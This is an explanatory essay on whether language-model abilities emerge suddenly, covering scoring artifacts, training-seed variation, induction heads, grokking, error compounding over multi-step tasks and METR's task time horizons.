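| Probabilities given to A, B, C and D | Average Brier score | Questions right |
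|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1.5 | 25% |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.75 | 25% |

A model can halve its Brier score by becoming less overconfident, without learning any answers. Only a score below 0.75 is evidence of knowledge. When Du and colleagues applied this baseline to the LaMDA results, only the largest model beat it on the four tasks where the jumps had supposedly disappeared. They had to guess that the published scores were divided by the number of options. The guess is reasonable because the smallest model would otherwise have one implausibly good score.

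The probability of the correct answer can mislead in a similar way. A model that gets better at English will assign higher probabilities to both the right and the wrong options, but the test depends on the difference between them. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) compared 12 BIG-bench tasks that improved steadily with six that showed breakthroughs. On the breakthrough tasks, performance rose steeply once validation perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss, dropped below 8. A growing gap between the probabilities of the right and wrong options drove the improvement.

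I find this the most convincing reply to the "mirage" argument because it shows that a continuous score can be smooth only because it measures the wrong thing. But Du and colleagues found a kink, not a jump. In their formula, performance is zero above the critical loss and can rise gradually from zero as the loss falls below it. The giant cluster in a random network behaves the same way as the number of links passes its threshold. Both are real thresholds, though neither involves a discontinuity.

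### Tasks that need every step

Boaz Barak, who gave the hurdle example in Windows on Theory, reached a different conclusion from Schaeffer's. He accepts the mathematics of compounding but argues that many real tasks, especially those that involve reasoning, require every step to be right. For example, a proof that is 90% correct is of little use to someone who wants a working one. He concludes that an all-or-nothing score describes such tasks correctly.

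Barak still considers prediction difficult. To make predictions with the compounding formula, a researcher has to know the steps in a task and measure each one separately. Often nobody knows how to divide a task into steps until a person or a model has solved it.

*Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) examines a benchmark of multi-step questions in Korean whose steps are known. Across 19 models, scores stayed near zero and then rose sharply. The researchers fitted a line to each step's accuracy in the 14 weaker models and used those lines to predict the results of the five best. They suggest that errors accumulating over the steps may explain the jump, since one of the final steps was simple division, which nobody would call an emergent ability.

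Schaeffer and Barak therefore agree about more than the titles of their papers suggest. A user sees answers change suddenly from nearly always wrong to mostly right, while an engineer who measures single steps may see steady improvement. Whether the change is "real" depends on whether the word refers to the answers or to the single steps.

### Examples in the prompt

Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?*, questioned whether the models had acquired separate abilities. In-context learning is the use of examples in a prompt to work out what to do. According to Berti and colleagues, Lu's team tested models from four families on 22 tasks, with and without examples. Without examples, the models did barely better than guessing on every task except Hindu Knowledge, which depends on memory, and Nonsense Word Grammar, which depends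 on knowledge of grammatical form. Lu and colleagues concluded that the supposed emergent abilities come from a combination of in-context learning, memory and linguistic knowledge. They think that training a model to follow instructions mostly teaches it to use in-context learning without being shown examples.

In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, Havlík (2025) objects that examples in a prompt are just one kind of input, not outside help. A network does nothing until it receives an input. If a large model can use the examples and a small one can't, the difference lies in the models.

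Havlík is right about that, but Lu's finding matters for counting thresholds. If 20 tasks depend on the ability to learn from examples (in-context learning), their jumps might be one jump measured 20 times. This would fit the percolation account of Lubana and colleagues, in which several tasks improve together because they share something the model has learned. It would also leave open how suddenly in-context learning itself improves. Berti and colleagues add that the tested models are now old and that newer models do well on hard mathematics and science questions, so the results may not apply to the newer models.

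### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have since reported sharp changes under continuous scores, and gradual changes in large collections of models. Berti and colleagues describe an experiment by Gu and colleagues (2025), who trained models on web text mixed with invented biographies. Below a critical share of biographies, a model memorised almost none of them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. There was also a critical model size. Both transitions appeared in the loss, so a harsh score can't be responsible. The proposed explanation is that a model with limited capacity does best to learn common patterns first, and starts learning the biographies only when they would reduce the loss more for the same capacity.

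*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous statistics of the text small models produce, such as word length, change abruptly at the same point in training. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) finds that repeated training runs can split into successes and failures even when the score is continuous.

Sun and Wang (2025) analysed thousands of models from a public leaderboard and, according to Berti and colleagues, found no sharp transition on any of the 12 benchmarks. The curves were continuous but uneven, and performance on some of the harder tests declined above about 84 billion parameters.

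Jumps are hard to detect in a collection this varied. The models differ in design and training data, so if each improved suddenly at a different size, the average would still rise smoothly. The vocabulary checklists had the same problem.

Averaging over questions can hide changes in models and then make an improvement look sudden. Suppose half the questions on a four-choice test are easy and half contain a tempting wrong answer. Small models guess and get 25% of both. Medium-sized models get 40% of the easy questions but only 10% of the tricky ones, because they have learned enough to pick the tempting answer. Their average is still 25%, so the curve looks flat. If large models then get 60% and 40%, the average seems to jump to 50%. Berti and colleagues discuss work that found opposing trends of this kind in real benchmarks. *From Approximation to Emergence* therefore recommends checking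 whether a jump remains when researchers change the score, separate easy from hard questions or reword the prompt, and looking for a mechanism inside the model.

Few of the jumps reported in 2022 have been through all these checks, and according to Berti and colleagues, researchers have not yet tested most of the 137 abilities on Wei's list for an internal mechanism. The results of Du and Gu now make it hard to maintain that every jump is an artifact of the score. But many of the original examples look like artifacts, or at least like gradual improvements measured at too few model sizes.

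### No fixed size

An ability can appear at different parameter counts in different models. Wei and colleagues never claimed otherwise, and their paper gives examples. On 14 BIG-bench tasks, PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance, while LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training data may be one reason. One team found that training on instructions helped only models with at least 68 billion parameters, but another soon got similar results with 11 billion.

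Models have since become far more capable at every size. In a *MIRAGE* (2024) test of adding single-digit numbers, Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters scored 51%, while the newer Llama 3, with only 8 billion, scored 99%. The closed models tested, such as GPT-4, got everything right.

MMLU allows a longer comparison. The scores below are published results, and the compute figures for the last three models are calculated at six operations per parameter per token.

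| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 0.3 trillion | 3 × 10²³ | 44% |
| Chinchilla (2022) | 70 billion | 1.3 trillion | 6 × 10²³ | 68% |
| LLaMA (2023) | 13 billion | 1 trillion | 8 × 10²² | 47% |
| Phi-3-mini (2024) | 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 8 × 10²² | 69% |
| Qwen2.5 (2024) | 0.5 billion | 18 trillion | 5 × 10²² | 47% |

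In 2022, Wei and colleagues found that versions of GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than chance (25%) on the MMLU test. Two years later, a model with half a billion parameters beat GPT-3, a model 350 times its size. Some of the gain may come from training data that resemble or include the exam questions, but the earlier threshold of 70 to 280 billion parameters was clearly not a property of the task.

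Training compute changed much less. The three newer models used between a sixth and a quarter as much as GPT-3, but several times more than the models that scored at chance in 2022. If there is a threshold, it probably depends more on how much a model has learned than on its size, as Du and colleagues proposed.

Many of the original tasks are no longer difficult for the best models. Berti and colleagues report that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024, solved 96% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, a set on which Du's models had stayed at chance for much of their training. BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of 23 difficult tasks, includes six of the 45 tasks on which no model beat chance in 2022, among them multi-step arithmetic and tracking shuffled objects. In 2025 researchers at Google DeepMind published a harder replacement for BIG-Bench Hard because the best models had nearly perfect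 scores on many of its tasks.

No single loss value marks the threshold for every model, either. Loss depends on the training text and how developers divide it into tokens, so a loss of 2.2 in Du's models can't be compared directly with 2.2 in another family. Elhady and colleagues (2025) found two models that predicted text equally well but differed greatly in what they could do.

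## Repeated training runs and what changes inside the network

Two networks can end up with different abilities even if they have the same size, design and training data. Training starts from random parameter values and usually presents the data in random order, and a random seed determines both. Most charts of ability against model size show one run per size, so a jump between two sizes may come from the extra parameters or from the choice of seed.

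In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues measured how much luck matters by training small transformers hundreds of times on each of two tasks. In the addition task, the networks trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40-digit numbers. They wrote each answer backwards, with markers to show which digits belong together. In the counting task, the networks trained on sequences of up to 30 numbers and were tested on sequences of 60. The researchers used 200 random seeds at each network size for addition and 250 for counting.

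### Two clusters at one size

At many sizes the results formed two clusters, with some networks handling longer problems than those in their training and the others almost always failing. On the counting task, seed 93 gave a curve with a sharp jump, while seed 205 gave steady improvement. Neither seed is special, because the same seed produces unrelated starting values in networks of different sizes.

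The average score across training runs can rise smoothly while the typical run's score jumps. Suppose successful runs score 90% and failed runs score 2%. As the share of successful runs gradually grows, the average rises with it, but the typical score jumps from 2% to 90% when that share passes half.

| Network size | Runs that succeed | Average score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 30% | 28% | 2% |
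| Medium | 45% | 42% | 2% |
| Large | 55% | 50% | 90% |
| Very large | 70% | 64% | 90% |

A researcher who trained just one network of each size would see a single clean jump 39% of the time. About half the time, the score would fall at some point as the networks got larger.

The addition results had the same pattern. The most common score jumped at a certain size, but the average rose more evenly, as did the share of runs that got more than 20% of the sums right. On the counting task, the average score fell and then rose as networks got wider. Successful runs improved steadily throughout, so the average dipped because a smaller share of runs succeeded.

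There was also a real threshold, at a smaller size than the jump in the typical run. Highly successful addition networks suddenly appeared at three layers when each layer had eight attention heads, or at two heads per layer when there were six layers. Zhao and colleagues call this the minimum capacity for the task. Its position is a little uncertain, since an appendix lists two-layer networks among those with the clearest clusters, and even 200 failures in a row would not rule out a success rate of up to 1.5%. But on the counting task, single-layer networks failed at every width tested, although they were almost perfect at the lengths they were trained on.

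A chart with one run per size can greatly overstate the size an ability requires, because some smaller networks may learn it in only a minority of runs.

### Why a continuous score doesn't remove the clusters

Scoring by exact match could create two clusters by itself, because small errors compound over a 40-digit answer. Even if the networks' error rates per digit were spread evenly over a wide range, their scores would cluster near 0% and 100%, as on the six-question test for children.

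Zhao and colleagues therefore also measured the loss on the worst token in each answer and averaged it over the test. This score changes continuously with the network's predictions. They used the worst token because errors are rare, and averaging over a whole answer would hide them. The two clusters remained, most clearly at sizes where successes and failures were both common. On the counting task, the failures spread out into a broad hump.

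Few addition networks therefore fell between the clusters, and this wasn't an artifact of the score. But a network that is badly wrong about one digit can still score as poorly as one that is wrong about many, so the clusters don't show how much the networks differ on the rest of the sum.

### Retraining part of a language model

Training a large language model from scratch 80 times would be very expensive. Zhao and colleagues instead reset the last attention layer and output layer of two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, to new random values. They then trained each whole model further on mixtures of news text and practice questions for the multiple-choice exam MMLU. They report 80 restarts for each mixture, although an appendix gives 20 for the larger model.

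| MMLU questions in the mixture | Scores of the 0.5-billion-parameter models |
|---|---|
| 5% | Most near 0% |
| 10% | One cluster near 0%, another at 25% or more |
| Over 20% | All around 25% or more |

With the 10% mixture, all the larger models scored around 25% or more. The smaller models' loss on the questions also had more than one peak, and a statistical test ruled out a single peak (p < 0.001). But their loss on the training data as a whole had one smooth peak.

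Guessing among four options gives 25%, so a model that scores near zero isn't answering with one of the options. The clusters differ mainly in whether the model has learned the answer format. The restarts also shared nearly all their original parameters, which already held most of what the model knew. The experiment shows that luck can decide whether a model recovers a skill, but it may not show how much luck matters when a model first acquires one.

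Models trained from scratch on simple English showed a different kind of split. They had to turn "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into a question. The correct rule moves the main auxiliary verb, "does", to the front. A simpler rule moves the first auxiliary and gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" Every practice question fitted both rules. The models also copied statements, and the researchers varied how many of these had a clause in the middle. Statements with such a clause favour the correct rule.

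When 90% of the statements had this structure, three-layer models clustered around 70% correct. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0%. The six-layer models applied a rule more consistently, though it was sometimes the wrong one. Here even the average could jump, rising from near 0% to about 80% when the share of such statements reached 10%.

### How a model learns to copy

Counting successes and failures doesn't show what the successful networks learned. The best-understood example of a learned mechanism is a circuit that copies earlier text. It depends on attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information from one token's position to another.

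At each position, a head computes a query, which describes the information to look for, and a key, which describes the information available there. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at earlier positions, and gives more weight to the positions that match better. The head then combines information from these positions in proportion to their weights. The full set of weights is the head's attention pattern.

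Suppose a text mentions "Ada Lovelace" and later reaches "Ada" again, and each name is a single token. Two heads can work together to predict "Lovelace":

1. A head in an early layer always attends to the previous token. At "Lovelace", it adds the information that the token before was "Ada".
2. A head in a later layer, at the second "Ada", has a query that matches positions preceded by "Ada". Most of its weight goes to "Lovelace".
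3. The later head copies what it finds there, which makes "Lovelace" more probable as the next token.

The later head is called an induction head. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that a standard transformer needs two layers for this because "Lovelace" and the second "Ada" share no information until the early head has run. The circuit doesn't store the name in its parameters, so it works equally well on a pair of random tokens.

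Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training. They measured how much better a model predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th, since a model that uses context well should predict later tokens better. The difference in loss was under 0.15 early in training, then rose to about 0.4 between 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens and stayed there. At a difference of 0.4, the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50.

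Induction heads formed in the same period, and the overall loss curve had a visible bump. The models got better at predicting repeated phrases but worse at predicting text where a repetition was broken. In the opening of a Harry Potter book, for instance, they became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because every earlier "Mrs" had been followed by "Dursley".

Single-layer models showed none of these changes. Olsson and colleagues then altered the design so that each key could include information from the previous token, which made the early head unnecessary. With this design, single-layer models improved too, and deeper models improved earlier in training. When the researchers removed the induction heads from small models made only of attention layers, almost all the benefit of context disappeared. For large models, they had only correlational evidence, from about 15 snapshots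 of each training run.

They also suggested that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in large models. That now looks doubtful for learning from solved examples in a prompt. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) reports that Yin and Steinhardt found a different set of heads responsible for this kind of learning.

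### Why attention patterns can form abruptly

*The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2025) analyses a model that receives a sequence of random vectors and has to transform one of them in a fixed way. The model must learn which vector to transform and how. At the start, attention is spread evenly, so in a sequence of 512 vectors the relevant one gets only 0.2% of the weight, and the model gets a very weak signal about the correct transformation. Until it has learned part of the transformation, attending to the right vector doesn't help, so the attention pattern hardly changes either. Once both have improved a little, each speeds up the other, and the loss drops sharply.

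In this model, doubling the length of the sequence roughly doubles the time before the drop, and repeating the relevant vector twice roughly halves it. More realistic transformers behaved similarly, but doubling the length multiplied the delay by about 1.7.

The attention pattern can improve before the loss does. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, trained a small transformer to read 16 numbers and output the sum of each neighbouring pair. The share of attention on the correct numbers rose gradually from near 0 to about 0.8, and it was already rising while the loss was almost flat. During this time, the model got the first output right because it only had to copy a number, but its other outputs tended to repeat.

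The researchers then multiplied the attention on the correct positions by ten, which made the plateau much shorter. Reducing this attention made the plateau longer. A network that started with a fully trained attention layer had no real plateau, but one that started with its other parts fully trained still did. The attention pattern was therefore the bottleneck, at least on this task. The model used linear attention, which had prevented a jump when Lavie and colleagues varied the amount of data, but here it didn't prevent one over the course of training.

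### Moving attention patterns to an earlier checkpoint

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for the same bottleneck in real language models. They used ten training runs of Pythia models at each of five sizes: 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Of these 50 runs, 45 came from *PolyPythias* (2025), which added them to the original set.

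In one test, the prompt contained a string of numbers followed by the same string without its last number, and the model had to supply the missing one. All ten training runs at each of the two largest sizes produced models that could do this, but some of the smaller models never could. Models of the same size acquired the ability at very different times, though larger models acquired it earlier on average.

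The probability of the correct token stayed very low for much of training, then rose sharply between two consecutive checkpoints (saved copies of the model). Similar jumps occurred when the models had to finish a repeated word, continue a numbered list, or work out whether "John" or "Mary" was receiving something.

They then copied attention patterns from the checkpoint just after the jump into the one just before it. They ran the prompt through the later checkpoint and recorded each head's attention pattern. Then they ran the same prompt through the earlier checkpoint, replacing one head's pattern with the later one and changing nothing else. After testing every head this way, they chose the 16 whose later patterns raised the correct token's probability the most and replaced all 16 patterns at once. This closed most of the gap between the two checkpoints. The earlier model could already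 process the information well enough once its attention was on the right tokens.

For the string of numbers, one of these heads attended to the previous token and another did the copying, as in an induction circuit. Before the jump, both had spread their attention almost evenly. Lubana and colleagues' definition of emergence requires a structure that researchers can measure separately from performance, and attention patterns nearly meet that requirement.

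This is causal evidence, which the older work on large models lacked, but the results may exaggerate how sudden the changes are. Later in training, the checkpoints are 1,000 steps (about 2 billion tokens) apart, so the probability could have risen gradually between them. Probability also changes faster in the middle of its range. If a token's log-odds rise steadily from −10 to +10, its probability stays below 2% for the first 30% of the time and above 98% for the last 30%.

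Baherwani and colleagues also based each result on a single prompt, because performance jumps at different times on different examples of the same task. The ability would appear more gradually in an average over many examples. When they checked several copying prompts, only seven of the ten largest models solved all of them, although all ten had solved the original prompt.

The selected heads overlapped between prompts about five times as much as chance would predict, so the models seem to reuse part of the mechanism. But the researchers chose the 16 heads on the same prompt they used to test the transplant, so it might be less effective on a new prompt than this test suggests.

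### When timing is predictable

Not all of this is random. Aoyama and colleagues found that two settings, the number of texts per training step (B) and the length of each text in tokens (C), predict when induction heads form:

tokens needed ≈ 574,000 × B^0.63 × C^0.38.

The predicted value is about 46 million tokens with 16 texts of 1,024 tokens per step, and about 820 million with the settings used for Pythia, 1,024 texts of 2,048 tokens. Predicted and observed values had a correlation of 0.986 across models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and model size made no significant difference. Six of the settings gave similar results with three different seeds.

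The two teams measured different things, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with the scattered timings in Baherwani's experiment. Aoyama and colleagues measured whether any head had the right attention pattern on random repeated tokens, while Baherwani and colleagues tested whether the model's top prediction for one particular prompt was correct. A copying head may form on schedule, but it may take longer, with more variation between runs, before the model can apply it to a long string or its output overrides other predictions. Consistent with this, the simple repeated-word ability appeared early even in the smaller Pythia models.

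### Sparse patterns and long contexts

Because nobody knows the correct attention pattern for an English sentence, Baherwani and colleagues also made up tasks with known patterns. In one, the network is given 16 random bits and has to produce 16 more. Each new bit is 1 if an odd number of certain earlier bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. When each output bit depended on three earlier bits, the loss fell in a series of sudden drops. Each drop came when the network learned which bits mattered for one more output, and the order in which it learned the outputs varied with the random seed.

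Patterns that used one bit or all of them were easiest to learn, and those that used about half were hardest. With 8 input bits, the network learned every kind of pattern. With 32, it learned almost nothing except the two easiest kinds within 10,000 steps. The number of possible patterns probably explains part of this. There are 70 ways to choose half of 8 bits, 12,870 ways to choose half of 16, and about 600 million ways to choose half of 32.

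Half-and-half patterns also require more arithmetic, but that wasn't the main obstacle. When the researchers added a bias towards the correct positions, a network that had made almost no progress in 10,000 steps on the 8-of-16 task learned it in under 1,000.

In the other task, a row of coloured cells changes step by step, and each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. The network must work out which of 256 rules is in use. The relevant cells are always in the same small window, but longer rows greatly delayed learning, and with 512 cells the network made no progress in 10,000 training steps. A bias towards the correct window reduced the delay to about 100 training steps, however long the row was. Longer surrounding text can therefore make a learnable task seem impossible, although more training might eventually succeed.

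More attention heads helped on both tasks. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head learns separately, so having more heads makes it more likely that one will find a useful pattern. That could explain why larger language models acquire abilities earlier and more reliably. But making a network bigger didn't always help. On the bit task, networks with 8 or 12 layers failed where a single-layer network succeeded.

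### Grokking: progress before the jump

In the experiments above, the loss on the training data drops at about the same time as the new ability appears. In grokking, which Power and colleagues reported in 2022, the network's accuracy on new examples rises suddenly, long after it has learned to get its training examples right.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied a small transformer that adds two numbers and keeps the remainder after division by 113. In the same way, 9 plus 5 is 2 on a 12-hour clock. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all of these right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the rest rose to nearly 100%.

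The trained network uses trigonometry. It represents each number as an angle on a circle, so adding two numbers, a and b, means adding their angles. For each possible answer c, it computes cos(w(a + b − c)), where w is the angle between consecutive numbers. The cosine is largest when c is the correct sum.

One circle would barely separate the right answer from the closest wrong answer, whose cosine is only about 0.15% lower. The network therefore combines five circles with different step sizes. A wrong answer that is close to the right one on one circle is usually far from it on others.

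Once the researchers knew the five step sizes, or frequencies, they could go back and measure the circuit throughout training. They calculated the loss with only these frequencies left in the output, and again with only these frequencies removed.

| Passes through the data | What changed inside | Accuracy on new pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | The network memorised its training pairs | Low |
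| 1,400 to 9,400 | The trigonometric circuit grew, and the network came to rely on it | Still low |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | The memorised answers faded | Rose suddenly to nearly 100% |

Accuracy on new pairs jumped after most of the circuit had formed. Until then, the memorised solution interfered with the circuit on those pairs. Training included weight decay, which shrinks all the parameters slightly at each step. This favours the circuit, which solves the task with smaller parameters than memorisation needs. Without weight decay or something similar, the networks didn't grok. With enough training data, accuracy on old and new pairs rose together.

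The behaviour changed suddenly, although the mechanism had been growing for thousands of passes. This gradual growth doesn't show that the jump was predictable, because Nanda and colleagues needed the finished network to find the five frequencies. They also say they have no general way of telling in advance when such a change will happen.

Later work has tried to explain how the frequencies arise from random starting values. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes this to a "lottery ticket mechanism". In machine learning, a lottery ticket is a part of a network whose random starting values happen to suit the task. If that is right, chance affects the details of the circuit even when every run gains the same ability, as in Nanda's five main runs, which all grokked.

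### Many jumps, one smooth loss curve

In the percolation account of scaling, a model's loss falls smoothly even though it learns clusters of data one at a time. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reaches a similar result without assuming percolation, by treating the loss as an average over a huge number of small jumps. It calls pieces of knowledge or skill "quanta" and assumes that a model either has a quantum or lacks it. Models learn the most useful quanta first, and the usefulness of each depends on how often it helps predict a token.

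Suppose the k-th most common skill helps on a share of tokens proportional to 1/k^(α+1), where α is a positive constant, and every skill lowers the loss by the same amount on the tokens where it helps. After a model has learned the first n skills, the loss it could still remove is proportional to the sum of the rarer skills' shares, which is roughly proportional to n^(−α). If each skill uses the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to the model's size, so this loss falls as a power of size, as researchers observe.

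With α = 0.4, going from 100 skills to 200 removes 24% of the remaining avoidable loss, but the 101st skill alone removes only about 0.4%, and the 10,000th about 0.004%. A gain that small would be invisible on a chart of the overall loss, even if it completely changed the model's answers on the few tokens that need that skill.

Michaud and colleagues built a dataset to match these assumptions. In each of its 500 puzzles, the network had to determine whether an odd number of three particular bits were 1. The most common puzzle appeared about 6,000 times as often as the rarest. The networks learned each puzzle suddenly, roughly from most to least common, and the average loss fell smoothly, following a power law. When the researchers changed the network's size, the order was less regular, perhaps because the random starting values affected which puzzles the network learned.

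The pattern is less clear in real language models. In Pythia models of different sizes, the loss on some tokens dropped at one size, but on most tokens it improved at several. The researchers suggest that most predictions depend on several skills, as a person's height depends on many genes. They concede that mostly gradual learning might be a simpler explanation, and that a sharp drop on a single token could be noise, because they had only one run per size. They say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns comes in separate pieces.

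*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) introduces a method for separating some of the skills that affect the same token. The method splits each change in loss into the parts caused by movement along different directions in the model's parameter space, then groups examples whose loss changed at similar times along the same direction. On three-digit addition, grouping by ordinary loss separated only the digit positions, while the new method also picked out the examples that require carrying a one. This supports the idea that smooth improvement can hide jumps, but it doesn't show that all smooth improvement consists of them.

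The model would also explain why luck affects single abilities much more than overall loss. Suppose each of 1,000 equally useful skills has a 50% chance of appearing in a given run, independently of the others. Two runs would differ on about half the skills, but most runs would have between 470 and 530 skills, so their losses would be nearly the same. Similarly, the MMLU scores of Zhao's retrained models formed two clusters, while their training losses had a single peak. *PolyPythias* also reports that language modelling was largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions.

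Repeated runs could directly test the assumption that skills are separate. If a token depends on a single skill, its loss at a given model size should form two clusters across seeds, with more runs in the lower-loss cluster as models grow. If learning is gradual, the losses should form one cluster that shifts steadily lower with model size. The Pythia runs already provide ten seeds at each of five sizes. Ten seeds are too few to identify two clusters confidently for any one token, but researchers could look for the pattern across millions of tokens.

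## Long tasks: how small gains per step extend what can be finished

Even if a language model's skills all improve gradually, it can go from almost never finishing a long job to usually finishing it, because small errors compound over the actions in a job just as they do over the tokens in a single answer. This matters more now that people use language models as agents, which work through a job on their own by running programs, searching the web and editing files.

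### The even-odds formula

Suppose each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and one failed step ruins the job. The chance of completing t steps is then p^t. To find the length at which success and failure are equally likely, set p^t = 0.5 and take logarithms. This gives t × ln(p) = ln(0.5), so

t = ln(0.5) / ln(p).

| Chance that each step succeeds | Steps completed with even odds | Chance of finishing a 100-step job |
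|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 0.003% |
| 98% | 34 | 13% |
| 99% | 69 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 90% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 99% |

When errors are rare, t, the number of steps an agent has a 50% chance of completing without a mistake, is about 0.69 divided by the error rate per step, so halving the error rate doubles t. Raising the accuracy of each step from 99% to 99.9% would hardly show on a test of single steps. But it can turn an agent that usually fails into one that usually succeeds at a long task such as moving a company's records to a new database, where one wrong step can make the database useless.

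*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses this formula to argue that short tests can make progress look slower than it is. For the even-odds length to rise from 1 step to 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, step accuracy has to rise from 50% to 71, 84, 92, 96 and 98%. The accuracy gains shrink even though the length grows exponentially.

The formula has no threshold at 80% accuracy or anywhere else, although they describe the growth in length as sharp above 80%. A threshold comes from the length of a particular job. For a 100-step job, the chance of finishing rises from 10% to 90% as step accuracy goes from 97.7% to 99.9%. Although this range looks narrow, the error rate has to fall about 22-fold to cross it, and the factor is nearly the same for longer jobs. If the error rate halved every seven months, this would take about two and a half years.

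### Adding up a long list

Sinha and colleagues wanted to know whether models fail at long tasks because they can't plan or because they make mistakes while carrying out a plan. They therefore supplied the plan and all the knowledge it required. Each model received a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with integers between −99 and 99. At every turn it got one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

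The researchers tested Qwen3 models with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion. All except the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. The largest Qwen3 model did best, but its chance of an error-free run still fell below 50% within 15 turns. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that would not have happened until turn 69. A 50% chance at 15 turns corresponds to an accuracy of about 95.5% per turn, so first-turn accuracy was a poor guide to later accuracy. The first turn was also easier, because the total starts at zero and the model only has to copy a number.

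Larger models kept the total correct for more turns, and the benefit of extra size showed no sign of shrinking. Sinha and colleagues didn't fit a scaling law, since they had at most four sizes from one family. But the result is informative because the larger models had no advantage in knowledge or planning, only in how reliably they repeated an easy operation.

Accuracy also fell as the turns went by. To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with made-up ones containing a chosen share of errors. With a correct history, the models were still somewhat less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, which suggests that long inputs cause some of the decline. The more errors the history contained, the worse the models did. Models with over 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but errors in the history lowered their accuracy too.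 Sinha and colleagues call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained to continue a text plausibly will continue a text full of mistakes with more mistakes.

However, self-conditioning can't explain why the error-free runs ended so early, because a model has none of its own mistakes to imitate until it makes one. The effect matters in tasks that can still succeed after an early mistake, because that mistake makes another more likely. Sinha and colleagues read records of failed agents on three more realistic benchmarks and estimated that between 20% and 48% of the failures seemed to follow this pattern, though it is often hard to judge whether a single step in such a record was right.

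Qwen3 models that reasoned in writing before each answer did not have this problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Written reasoning also let models do far more in one turn. Even the largest models tested could not reliably add more than six numbers at once without it, but when using it, GPT-5 could add 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If step accuracy was constant, GPT-5 got 99.99% of steps right and Gemini 2.5 Pro 99.81%, so a difference of less than 0.2 percentage points per step led to an 18-fold difference in how many numbers they could add.

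### Measuring tasks in human time

Most real jobs don't divide into equal steps, so METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a job's length by how long it takes a skilled person. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's Thomas Kwa and colleagues timed people on software, machine-learning and security tasks and gave the same tasks to AI agents. They fitted a curve relating each agent's success rate to the human time. An agent's 50% time horizon is the human time at which its curve crosses 50%. The horizon measures difficulty rather than the agent's working time, since an agent that succeeds usually finishes several times faster than a person.

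In March 2025 the best agent, based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of 59 minutes, and horizons had been doubling about every 207 days. GPT-5 later reached about 2 hours and 17 minutes, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026.

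By then METR was running out of hard tasks, and the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In June, METR (2026) tried Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on its abilities. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements in November with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which credits its figures to The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

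The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, while a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. For the newest tasks, most of the human times are estimates. Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

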